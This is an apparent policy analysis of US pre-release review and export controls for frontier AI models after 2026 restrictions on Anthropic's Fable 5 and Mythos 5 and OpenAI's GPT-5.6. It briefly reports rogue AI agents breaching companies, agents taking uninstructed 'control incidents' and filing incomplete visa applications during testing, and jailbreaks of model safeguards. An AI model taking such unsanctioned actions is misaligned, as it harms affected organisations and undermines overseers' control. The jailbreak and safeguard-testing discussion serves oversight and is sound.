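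Officials have given only brief reasons for keeping the framework secret. Mitchell reports that its defenders cite national security and say the framework is still changing. The usual national-security argument is that publishing a threshold would help adversaries look for available models just below it and let developers train models to score slightly under it.

This is a good reason to hide the test questions and perhaps the passing score, but not to hide how a developer submits a model, how long the government takes to answer, or which official resolves a disagreement.

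Critics from the left and right object to the secrecy. In September, 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but asked it to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also said Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules for frontier AI.

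Some critics worry about the framework's effect on competition. A company that has read it can plan releases around the review and build suitable storage in advance. Nolan reports that some open-source developers fear customers may prefer models that seem "government-approved". Semafor found that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they know too little about the process.

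This disadvantage is probably small for most companies. Developers with models well behind the frontier would have nothing to submit and would avoid the cost of a review. Forlini also reports that several smaller companies attended the briefing. The disadvantage is more serious for a developer that has almost caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, since it may soon need to follow rules that it has never read and that its competitors helped shape.

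Other critics worry that nobody can contest secret criteria. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says that the public can't judge whether the government's benchmarks are any good. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the government secretly chooses the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that officials have done this, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if they did.

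Publishing the framework would help journalists and members of Congress notice unfair treatment. A developer would still need to base any court challenge on some other law, because section 5 prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government.

### What could the government publish?

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. On 4 August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, asked the administration how it decides to restrict a model. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) similarly requests an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

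The framework could have the same format. The table gives one way to divide it.

| Part of the framework | Could be public | Could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | A description of the abilities that bring a model within the framework | Test questions, answers and scoring details |
| Submission | How to apply, deadlines and what the developer must provide | The developer's confidential information |
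| Handling | Minimum rules for storage, staff access and logs | Locations and details of the security systems |
| Trusted partners | Selection criteria and the number of partners in each sector | Names, if publishing them would create a security risk |
| Results | How many models the government reviewed and how long it took | Flaws that nobody has repaired yet |
| Disagreements | Who makes the final decision and how to ask for another test | Classified evidence about a particular model |

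Dangerous abilities can be described without revealing the test for them, as in OpenAI's public definition of its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A developer could compare its model with a description like that to decide whether to contact the government, while an attacker would learn very little from it.

The administration has also published commitments of this kind for a separate voluntary accord that six AI companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced deadlines for the companies to hire outside auditors, set minimum standards for their internal controls and have independent board committees review their compliance. Publishing deadlines for the pre-release review would be no more sensitive.

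It is harder to decide whether to publish the exact threshold. Outsiders would learn almost nothing just from knowing that a rule covers any model scoring above 60 per cent on an unseen test. But if the government also published every model's score, adversaries could identify the most capable model below the threshold. The government could avoid this by giving each developer its own result privately, which the order already allows.

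The names of trusted partners could also be sensitive, since a thief might target a small utility that has early access to a powerful hacking model. Publishing the selection criteria would carry much less risk, and foreign governments have a clear interest in them. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it is unclear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner. The White House could clarify this without naming any partners.

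## Did the temporary controls lead to standing review criteria?

The June 2026 controls probably made AI companies more willing to accept government review. But President Trump had ordered the review process ten days before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the controls did not create it. As of early December 2026, the controls have not led to public criteria that bind later models or officials, so a developer with a powerful new model can't look up how to avoid similar restrictions.

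### The review was already under way

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June gave agencies until 1 August to finish a review framework, and officials had drafted most of its terms in May. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor evaluate their models before and after release. Within days of Trump signing the order, OpenAI also said it would give the government early access under it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the order "gets the balance right".

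The controls and the review also had a common cause. The Center for American Progress traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had unusually strong hacking abilities. The same abilities worried the officials who later restricted Mythos 5. The framework followed the controls but did not necessarily result from them. If Lutnick had never written to Anthropic, the government would most likely still have completed a framework that August.

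The controls could still have changed what officials put in the framework, or how companies responded to it.

### Did the June dispute shape the criteria?

The June dispute was about a safeguard that failed after release. If it had shaped the framework, the framework would probably include rules on how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts, who has to report it, and how quickly the developer must fix it. Press accounts of the framework mention no such rules. They describe which models it covers, when developers should submit them, and how everyone must store them during the review.

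Those storage rules fit a later event better. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. Secure storage and limits on staff access might help contain an unreleased model that attacks someone, but they do nothing to stop a customer from jailbreaking a released one. The reported term that developers should submit a model as close as possible to its public release, when its safeguards are presumably ready to test, could reflect the June dispute. But officials would want a nearly finished model for capability tests too. The framework is secret, so it may include more about safeguards than the press accounts suggest.

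Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, on 26 June, is the most direct link between the controls and future standards. He wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for the Covered Models", according to Axios and the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. By "Covered Models" he apparently meant only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His letter of 30 June extended the commitment to future models, but neither letter contained any standards.

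Lutnick's wording also suggests that the review influenced the controls. On 26 June he restored Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", the term Trump's order had used for the first outside users of a new model. He seems to have relaxed the restriction by borrowing an arrangement the president had already ordered.

The government's later publications mostly address a different problem. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that AI agents cause during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. Actions that an attacker tricks the agent into taking count as instructed. Amazon's researchers deliberately got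 Fable 5 to look for software flaws, so their jailbreak would apparently fall outside the definition. The practices do recommend scoring incidents by severity, as Anthropic's draft scale does for jailbreaks.

The closest parallel to the events of June is a proposal. Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", a task force he announced in October, plans to examine whether AI developers should be legally required to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Anthropic had promised in June to report significant jailbreaks, and this requirement would extend something similar to its competitors. But the head of the task force, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, justified mandatory reporting with a different example. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications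 to the State Department during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

The best evidence that the controls affected other companies comes from the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick discussed the model with Altman on 24 June and, according to a source, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

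OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners two days later. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on the framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases", which did not yet exist.

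Officials seemed to have a rough idea of which models to worry about. A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's test results make this plausible. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. But it did not reach OpenAI's own "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete attack on its own.

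It is much less clear what a company had to do to satisfy the officials. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote on the day of the limited release that nobody knew the requirements. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that the administration itself didn't seem to know which safety practices would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. The Center for American Progress recounts the July approval but identifies no standard that GPT-5.6 had met.

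OpenAI tested its safeguards by searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, the kind Anthropic said nobody had found in Fable 5. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The June dispute may have encouraged this work, but OpenAI described weeks of testing, so some of it may have started before Lutnick's first letter.

### Was it fear of another letter?

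The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI agreed partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, and calls the June controls an "implicit threat" to every future frontier model. The timing fits, since OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after Lutnick's first letter, and The Information described staggered releases as a "new normal" after the confrontation. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler made the threat fairly explicit when he told Congress that BIS had tools to limit the spread of models whose developers didn't take part in the review.

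There is also evidence against this explanation. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models, and that officials were responding to GPT-5.6's abilities rather than becoming stricter in general. If so, the government would have made the same request without the Anthropic dispute.

But the earlier cooperation doesn't fully explain the limited release. Altman wrote on 26 June that OpenAI had planned an "open access launch" but changed the plan at the government's request. Showing a model to officials is a much smaller concession than letting them approve its customers. OpenAI may have made the larger concession because of the letter to Anthropic, or officials may have finished testing GPT-5.6 in late June and only then become worried.

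OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. Tillipman argues that the government's power as a customer is enough to make the review hard to refuse. The main frontier developers all want federal contracts, and in March they had seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute. An agency can make participation in the review a condition of winning a contract, or rate participants higher when it compares bids.

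Tillipman's main precedent is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and later became law. The frontier-model review could develop the same way, even if Lutnick never sent another letter.

Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, adds that the review's design encourages companies to take part. The government helps choose the first users of a new model, so participation can be a competitive advantage. Because the test is classified, a developer that wants to know whether its model is covered has to ask. Reddy acknowledges that a company could decline and bet that the government wouldn't escalate, but he thinks this is unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

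The June letter probably made refusal harder. Companies already knew the government could punish a supplier, but Lutnick showed it could also make a company withdraw its best models from the whole market within hours. That threat works even on a developer with no federal contracts. However, OpenAI had so many other reasons to cooperate that it might well have given the same answer without the letter. A developer that refused a similar request would be a better test, but no such refusal seems to have become public.

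### What does the release of Astra show?

GPT-6 Astra should have been a good test of whether the government had replaced its improvised handling of GPT-5.6 with a standing process. OpenAI released it in September, after officials had finished the framework. Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6, so it qualified for government review if "Mythos-like" abilities were enough to justify one.

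Public information about the release doesn't settle the question. OpenAI limited Astra's advanced security work to a small group of testers, but a company might do this under its own safety policy, with or without a government review. It is unclear whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long the government had access to it, or whether officials helped choose the testers.

The same uncertainty applies to any later model, since a developer and the government can complete a review without telling anyone. Outsiders know about the limits on GPT-5.6 partly because OpenAI announced them and complained. If another company quietly accepted similar limits, its customers might think the model was late.

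### Is this a licensing system?

Several critics argue that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. Ball had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and in late June he cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof that he was right. Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but thinks the order, the controls on Anthropic and the government's approval of GPT-5.6 together amount to one. He was still calling it a "de facto" licensing system in October.

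In an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts, the government can refuse, and the company faces a penalty if it acts without permission. The release of GPT-5.6 had some of these features. OpenAI waited for approval before a broad launch, and officials approved its early customers. But no law required OpenAI to wait, and the government did not announce a penalty for launching without approval.

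The administration's simplest reply is that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. But officials can pressure a company without citing the order, so the disclaimer is weak evidence of what they do in practice. Just Security made a better version of the argument before the June controls, pointing out that the government couldn't lawfully create a permit system without statutory authority and predicting that the courts would quickly block any attempt.

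That prediction assumes that someone sues. If a developer agrees to an informal request, it has little reason to challenge the request in court, and a judge has no formal decision to review. Even the formal restriction on Anthropic ended before a court could rule on it. Legal limits therefore do much less to protect companies that would rather cooperate than sue.

Defenders can also point out that companies had shared unreleased models with the government long before June. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, and no one called them licences. This is a good reason not to call all pre-release testing licensing. But the earlier agreements were about evaluating models, whereas in June the government decided which customers could use a model.

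"De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government handled GPT-5.6 for 13 days. The term is harder to defend for the period since, because outsiders don't know whether officials have held back another model.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) takes an intermediate position. Kristian Stout, the center's director of innovation policy, praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing but warned that a review based on classified tests could "grow teeth later". He wrote this on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's first letter.

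### Has BIS sent a second letter?

Another reply to the critics is that the government has not repeated the June controls. No second is-informed letter restricting an AI model appears to have become public, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because the government doesn't normally publish these letters.

A second letter as broad as the first would be hard to hide, since millions of people would notice if a popular model disappeared, but a narrower one could easily stay secret. If BIS told a developer to stop serving one suspicious company in Singapore, perhaps only the developer and that company would know. The public learned of the 2025 letter about Nvidia's H20 chip because Nvidia disclosed it to investors, but a developer without public shareholders might not have to disclose such a letter.

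The threat may be real even if BIS has sent no other letter, because officials don't need to carry out a threat against companies that do what they ask. But the lack of a second letter would fit equally well if officials had decided that the first one was a mistake.

### What binds the next model?

Lutnick's letters bind only Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that his final letter set no criteria for reimposing the restriction and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. It also left other developers without a standard to follow. Lutnick could restore the controls if "circumstances change", a condition broad enough to cover almost anything.

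The review framework could in theory apply to every developer, but it is voluntary and secret, and the president can replace the order behind it at any time. In their August *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, a group of Democratic senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns in June, but warned that even justified interventions can do wider harm if the standards are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable".

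On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document commits them to four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, for example for biological and cyber risks, and stop them from hacking other systems.
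2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. A board committee that reviews the company's compliance.

The White House later said that, under the Accord, the companies would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026, Reuters reports. By 31 January 2027, they are due to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold their first board reviews.

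These commitments have dates, but they don't provide criteria for government review. Each company will write its own minimum standards and pay its own auditor. The terms don't specify which models the government will want to test or when BIS might restrict one. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", meaning that nobody can enforce it in court. Because the president described the Accord as corporate "self-policing", Crowell & Moring sees it as a move away from the June order.

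The Super Intelligence Force might produce something more lasting. Trump announced it on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that at its first meeting, the group adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Clayton said the group had also agreed on a "protocol and path" for implementing the Accord.

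The task force's report is supposed to cover standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation. This assignment suggests that the August framework did not settle those standards. The participants may also disagree about what to recommend. David Sacks, an outside participant, lobbied against the June order before Trump signed it, while Clayton says the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat".

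Congress could make any recommendations more durable or try to reverse them. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and expects them to begin investigations in January. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has already criticised the task force for lacking a durable strategy with congressional authorization.

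### Chips: from private letters to a public rule

Private export letters have led to public standards before. In August 2022, BIS wrote to Nvidia and AMD requiring licences to send their most powerful AI chips to China and Russia. Six weeks later, it announced a public rule covering every manufacturer's chips above specified levels of performance.

This precedent suggests that a letter can be a quick first step while officials write a proper rule. If the Commerce Department had treated models the same way, it might have published a rule by late July 2026 describing which models needed a licence, and for which users and countries. Nearly six months after the first letter to Anthropic, it had not published one.

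BIS still writes rules of this kind for chips. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing power sets a numerical threshold and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS also kept the power to impose the requirement on individual companies by letter, so the letters supplement a published standard. But the rule covers chips and servers, not models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It also repealed the 2025 entry for model weights, so the export regulations contained fewer published criteria for models after the June controls than before them.

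Chips are much easier to write rules for, though. A manufacturer can calculate a chip's performance from its design, and the figure stays the same after the sale. Developers have to discover a model's hacking abilities by testing it, and someone may find a new jailbreak months later. BIS also had less to make permanent in 2026. Lutnick had withdrawn his restriction after 18 days, whereas the 2022 letters were still in force when BIS wrote the chip rule.

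Nor does every letter about chips lead to a public rule so quickly, as the H20 letter shows.

### Encryption: a review with a deadline

Encryption is a closer precedent for a standing review. In the early 1990s, the US government treated most strong encryption as a weapon and required an arms export licence. It moved control of most commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, and in 2000 it began allowing companies to export most of these products after a technical review.

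The current rules are in 15 CFR 740.17, part of the EAR. A company whose product needs a review sends BIS a technical description of the encryption, which also goes to reviewers at the NSA. Thirty days later, the company can start exporting to most customers without a licence, even if BIS hasn't replied. BIS can pause the 30-day period if information is missing, and exports of some sensitive products or to some government customers still require a licence. For many ordinary products, the company can classify the encryption itself and doesn't have to wait.

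The 30 days in the 2026 order work differently. An encryption exporter knows when it can go ahead if the government doesn't respond, but the order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for agreeing on the trusted partners.

| | Chips after 2022 | Encryption | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the restriction began | Private letters to two companies | Arms export licences | A private letter to one company |
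| Are the criteria public? | Yes, based on chip performance | Yes, based on the product's type and features | No |
| What if officials don't respond? | The exporter has to wait for a licence | The exporter can usually go ahead after 30 days | The developer can legally go ahead, but may fear a letter |

The encryption precedent suggests that export controls can develop into a predictable review, but that this may take years. Six months is therefore too soon to conclude that the June controls will never have this effect. Stout, however, thinks the encryption controls of the 1990s slowed innovation and protected established companies, which could afford to comply more easily than new ones.

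The analogy with encryption has limits. A reviewer can learn most of what matters about an encryption product from a technical description, but the NSA could not learn how well a model can hack into a bank from a description of its design. A one-off review also works better for a product whose encryption rarely changes than for a model whose safeguards may fail at any time, as some of Fable 5's did within about two days of its release.

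## How do export rules and evaluation standards affect each other?

For encryption products, BIS combines the licence requirement and the technical review in one procedure. For AI models, BIS imposes licence requirements while CAISI and the NSA run tests, and there is no public rule on how BIS must use the results. An evaluation could still help BIS decide whether to impose a control, what conditions to attach to a licence, and when to lift the control.

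### Evaluation as a trigger

BIS could require a licence for any model that scores above a set level on a government test. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could therefore work out their obligations without seeing the tests. She suggests that the government also publish thresholds for frontier models and keep its assessment methods classified.

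In June 2026, a test that Amazon's researchers ran on a handful of tasks triggered an export control. Nobody had set a threshold for the test, so Anthropic could not have known beforehand what result would lead to a restriction. The Commerce Department has not published the risk evaluation that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later cited.

### Evaluation as a licence condition

BIS can attach conditions to a licence. It could let a developer serve foreign customers as long as the developer regularly tests its safeguards, keeps them above a stated standard and reports new jailbreaks.

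No public record shows that BIS granted Anthropic a licence under the June controls. The nearest equivalent was the promises Anthropic made before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. These work a little like licence conditions, since Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises, but they contain nothing that a tester could measure.

A measurable licence condition would be hard to write. Suppose a licence required safeguards to block a known jailbreak in 99 per cent of attempts, about the rate Anthropic claims for its new classifier. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. Raising the standard to 99.9 per cent would reduce this to about 10 per cent. The developer could also ban accounts after a few blocked attempts, so a sensible condition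 would cover both the classifier's block rate and the developer's response to repeated attempts.

### Evaluation as the test for lifting a control

The events of June 2026 showed this role most clearly. Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of "diversion risks" when he relaxed the controls on 26 June, according to Axios, and again when he withdrew them four days later. But he did not publish the evaluations or the standard the models had met. Anthropic says CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the safeguard tests alone can't explain why foreigners needed a licence on 12 June but not on 30 June.

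Tests can reveal danger more easily than they can prove safety, so their results are better suited to justifying a control than to justifying its removal. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, testers would need to see about 3,000 attacks fail in a row, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they tried. If BIS required proof of safety, it would never lift a control. It has to decide how much risk to accept, and developers can't prepare for that decision unless BIS explains it.

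The developer also has to trust the tester. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, by November CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worried that officials could alter or mute its findings. Others thought closer ties to the president might bring it more influence and money.

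### Sorting customers and sorting models

Licensing decisions depend on who receives an item and where, but a model's evaluation result is the same whoever uses it. BIS therefore can't determine from a hacking score whether a French student should have access to the model.

For ordinary goods, BIS uses its control list and Country Chart to link an item's technical characteristics to the destinations that require a licence. It could do the same for models, for example by requiring a licence for China and Russia, but not for France, once a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability. In June, Lutnick skipped this step and restricted all foreigners after a test that had nothing to do with nationality.

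Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a control on weights would presumably treat them as the same item, however good Fable 5's safeguards were. But someone evaluating the finished products would treat them very differently. The safeguards can also change overnight while the weights stay the same, so a safeguard test result can go out of date long before an export classification does.

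### Diversion or misuse?

Diversion means that an item reaches a user, or serves a purpose, other than the one the government allowed. Officials looking for diversion want to know who owns a customer, who pays the bill, whether the customer resells access, and how well the developer guards its weights. A jailbreak test measures what anyone, including a law-abiding American, can make the model do, so it provides none of this information.

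Testers could measure diversion more directly by opening accounts under false names, or buying access through the proxy services that resell Claude in China, and recording how long the developer took to notice. Public evaluations of frontier models rarely include such tests.

According to Mondaq (2026), Anthropic updated its privacy policy in June to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. This change bears on diversion, but whether BIS considered it is not public.

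The government could reasonably reply that safeguards also affect diversion risk. A spy using a false account must get access and then get past the safeguards to do harm. If he has a 10 per cent chance of getting access and a 20 per cent chance of then jailbreaking the model, the combined risk is 2 per cent, and halving either figure halves it. BIS could therefore have lifted the controls because safeguards had improved, even if Anthropic's customer checks had not changed. This argument applies only to remote access because, as Just Security notes, an adversary that has the weights can run the model without restrictions.

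### Open-weight models escape both

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they fall outside export licensing, because the rules exclude published items. Evaluators can still test the model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but nobody can withdraw it if the results are bad. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, since serving a large model to many users takes a lot of them.

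Since the review framework reportedly excludes open-weight models too, a developer may be able to avoid both a review and a licence requirement by releasing its best model's weights instead of keeping them closed. This is a poor incentive, although few companies would give up their subscription income just to avoid a review.

### Why report a flaw?

In June, Anthropic promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Its reports could reach CAISI, which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. A developer that reports a flaw might therefore receive an is-informed letter from BIS.

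Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its model and cares only about avoiding a restriction. If it reports the flaw, there is a 20 per cent chance that the government will restrict the model. If it says nothing, there is a 30 per cent chance that someone else will report the flaw and, if that happens, a 50 per cent chance of a restriction, so the total risk is 15 per cent. These figures are invented to show why a developer might stay silent.

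A clear severity standard, such as the jailbreak scale Anthropic is drafting with other companies, could change a developer's decision about whether to report a flaw. If BIS announced that it would not restrict a model because of a low-scoring flaw, the risk that reporting one would lead to a restriction might fall from 20 to 2 per cent. BIS could also respond more harshly to developers that conceal flaws. It already tends to be more lenient towards exporters that report their own violations.

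The standard would also protect developers from exaggerated complaints by others. Amazon and at least five other companies contacted officials about Fable 5, and some companies that make such reports will be competitors of the developer. Anthropic complained in June that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". But a standard helps only if BIS follows it, and it would do little to encourage reports of the worst flaws, since those would still justify a restriction. A legal duty to report those flaws would probably work better.

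Without such a standard, export controls can also discourage caution. Anthropic made Fable 5's safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block, much larger than in any earlier launch. A wider margin gives researchers more blocks to bypass, most of them unimportant. If any bypass can lead to an export control, a developer might block fewer requests to reduce the number of reported bypasses.

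### Would British testers need a licence?

The UK's AISI is a foreign government body, so it counts as a foreign person. In December 2026 it does not appear to need a licence to test an American model, because no public control covers such models. It might have needed a licence under the June letter. News Times quotes Lutnick as requiring an "individually-validated license" for any foreign person, and the published wording does not exempt an allied government's testers.

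Whether Anthropic would need an export licence to let AISI test a model depends partly on the kind of access. If AISI sent prompts to a model on Anthropic's servers, the answer would depend on whether remote access is an export, which is unsettled. If Anthropic gave AISI a copy of the weights, the case for requiring a licence would be much stronger.

Export controls could therefore most hinder the most thorough testing. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive saved copies of models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation requires. Apollo was founded in London, so some of its staff may well be foreign persons. A control on weights or source code could require a licence for those staff, while someone in London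 who only tries to jailbreak the finished product would not need one.

A letter like the one in June could also stop foreign security researchers from testing a model. A researcher in Berlin who wanted to look for jailbreaks in Fable 5 would have been a foreign person using the model, so the government's response to one flaw would have shut out people who might find others.

### The White House asks Britain to wait

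The review process has limited British testing without any export control. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

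Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, to approved US organisations only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, which fits the official's account if American testers had finished with Astra first.

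The executive order helps explain the request because it gives the US government up to 30 days with a model before "other trusted partners" receive it. If AISI counts as one of those partners, it has to wait. If the US government used the full 30 days and the public release followed 13 days later, AISI would have about two weeks to test the model, compared with six if both governments had started together.

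Protecting American systems first is a sensible goal, and every additional tester is another place a dangerous model could leak from. But the United States gives up useful help. AP reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. If CAISI missed a flaw, AISI might find it while there was still time to fix it.

The administration reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they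 included Mythos 5.1. He expected the access to continue but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

It is still unclear whether the review framework itself limits sharing with foreign governments. Conner listed this as an open question on 13 October, after the reversal. An American developer that wants to work with the Japanese government, for example, would have to ask the White House what the rules are.

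### Foreign engineers

Rozenshtein's concern that a control could keep out the people needed for repairs applied in practice in June. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before its launch. It hasn't said how many of them were foreign nationals, but Lutnick's first letter would have required a licence for each foreign national to keep working with the model. His second letter allowed them to use Mythos 5, which may have helped because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model.

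Earlier officials tried to avoid this problem. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging-technology controls from the deemed export rule because it worried about the effect on business in the United States.

Classified testing excludes some of the same people. Normally only US citizens can get a security clearance, so an engineer with a green card usually couldn't see the details of an NSA test, even though she counts as a US person under export law. She might then have to fix a weakness in the model without knowing exactly how the testers found it.

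### Can a developer check everyone's nationality?

Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time in June, and would find it hard even with more warning. An internet address suggests where someone is, and a payment card shows where the bank is, but neither shows citizenship. A French student in Boston may have an American address, phone number and bank account. To be reasonably sure, Anthropic would have to examine passports or residence permits.

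Even a small error rate in identity checks would affect many users of a popular model. Suppose a model has 100 million users, half of them foreign persons, and an identity check that is right 99 per cent of the time. It would let in 500,000 foreign persons and lock out 500,000 Americans. Users would also have to hand over identity documents, which would create a new target for theft.

Business customers are harder still, because the developer may not know who at a company is using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company's internal tools, sales platform or autonomous agents may rely on a controlled model. For example, an American bank could use a vendor's software that automatically switches to the newest Claude model. If a contractor in Poland then uses that software, the bank may have unknowingly given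 a foreigner access to the model. The law firm advises companies to find every connection to a controlled model and identify which foreign employees and contractors can reach it.

BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power is more practical because it sorts customers by headquarters. National Law Review explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead. These checks are feasible because relatively few companies rent hundreds of advanced chips. They would work less well for individual subscribers, who have no headquarters, and front companies could still try to hide their owners.

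Evaluation could reduce the number of people a developer has to check. If tests show that a model is dangerous mainly when it helps with advanced hacking, the developer can leave ordinary use open and check only the people who ask for that help, perhaps a few hundred security teams instead of every user.

### One developer, three sets of rules

Suppose a Californian company has a closed frontier model. An Indian engineer on a work visa handles the weights in the company's office. An insurer in Munich uses the model online, and a German carmaker wants a copy to run on its own servers. AISI wants to test the model before release, either online or with a copy of the weights.

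The table holds only if no other export restriction applies. The middle column describes a hypothetical control that covers the weights for every country. It lacks the exceptions for foreign employees and allied companies that were in the 2025 entry, which BIS has since repealed.

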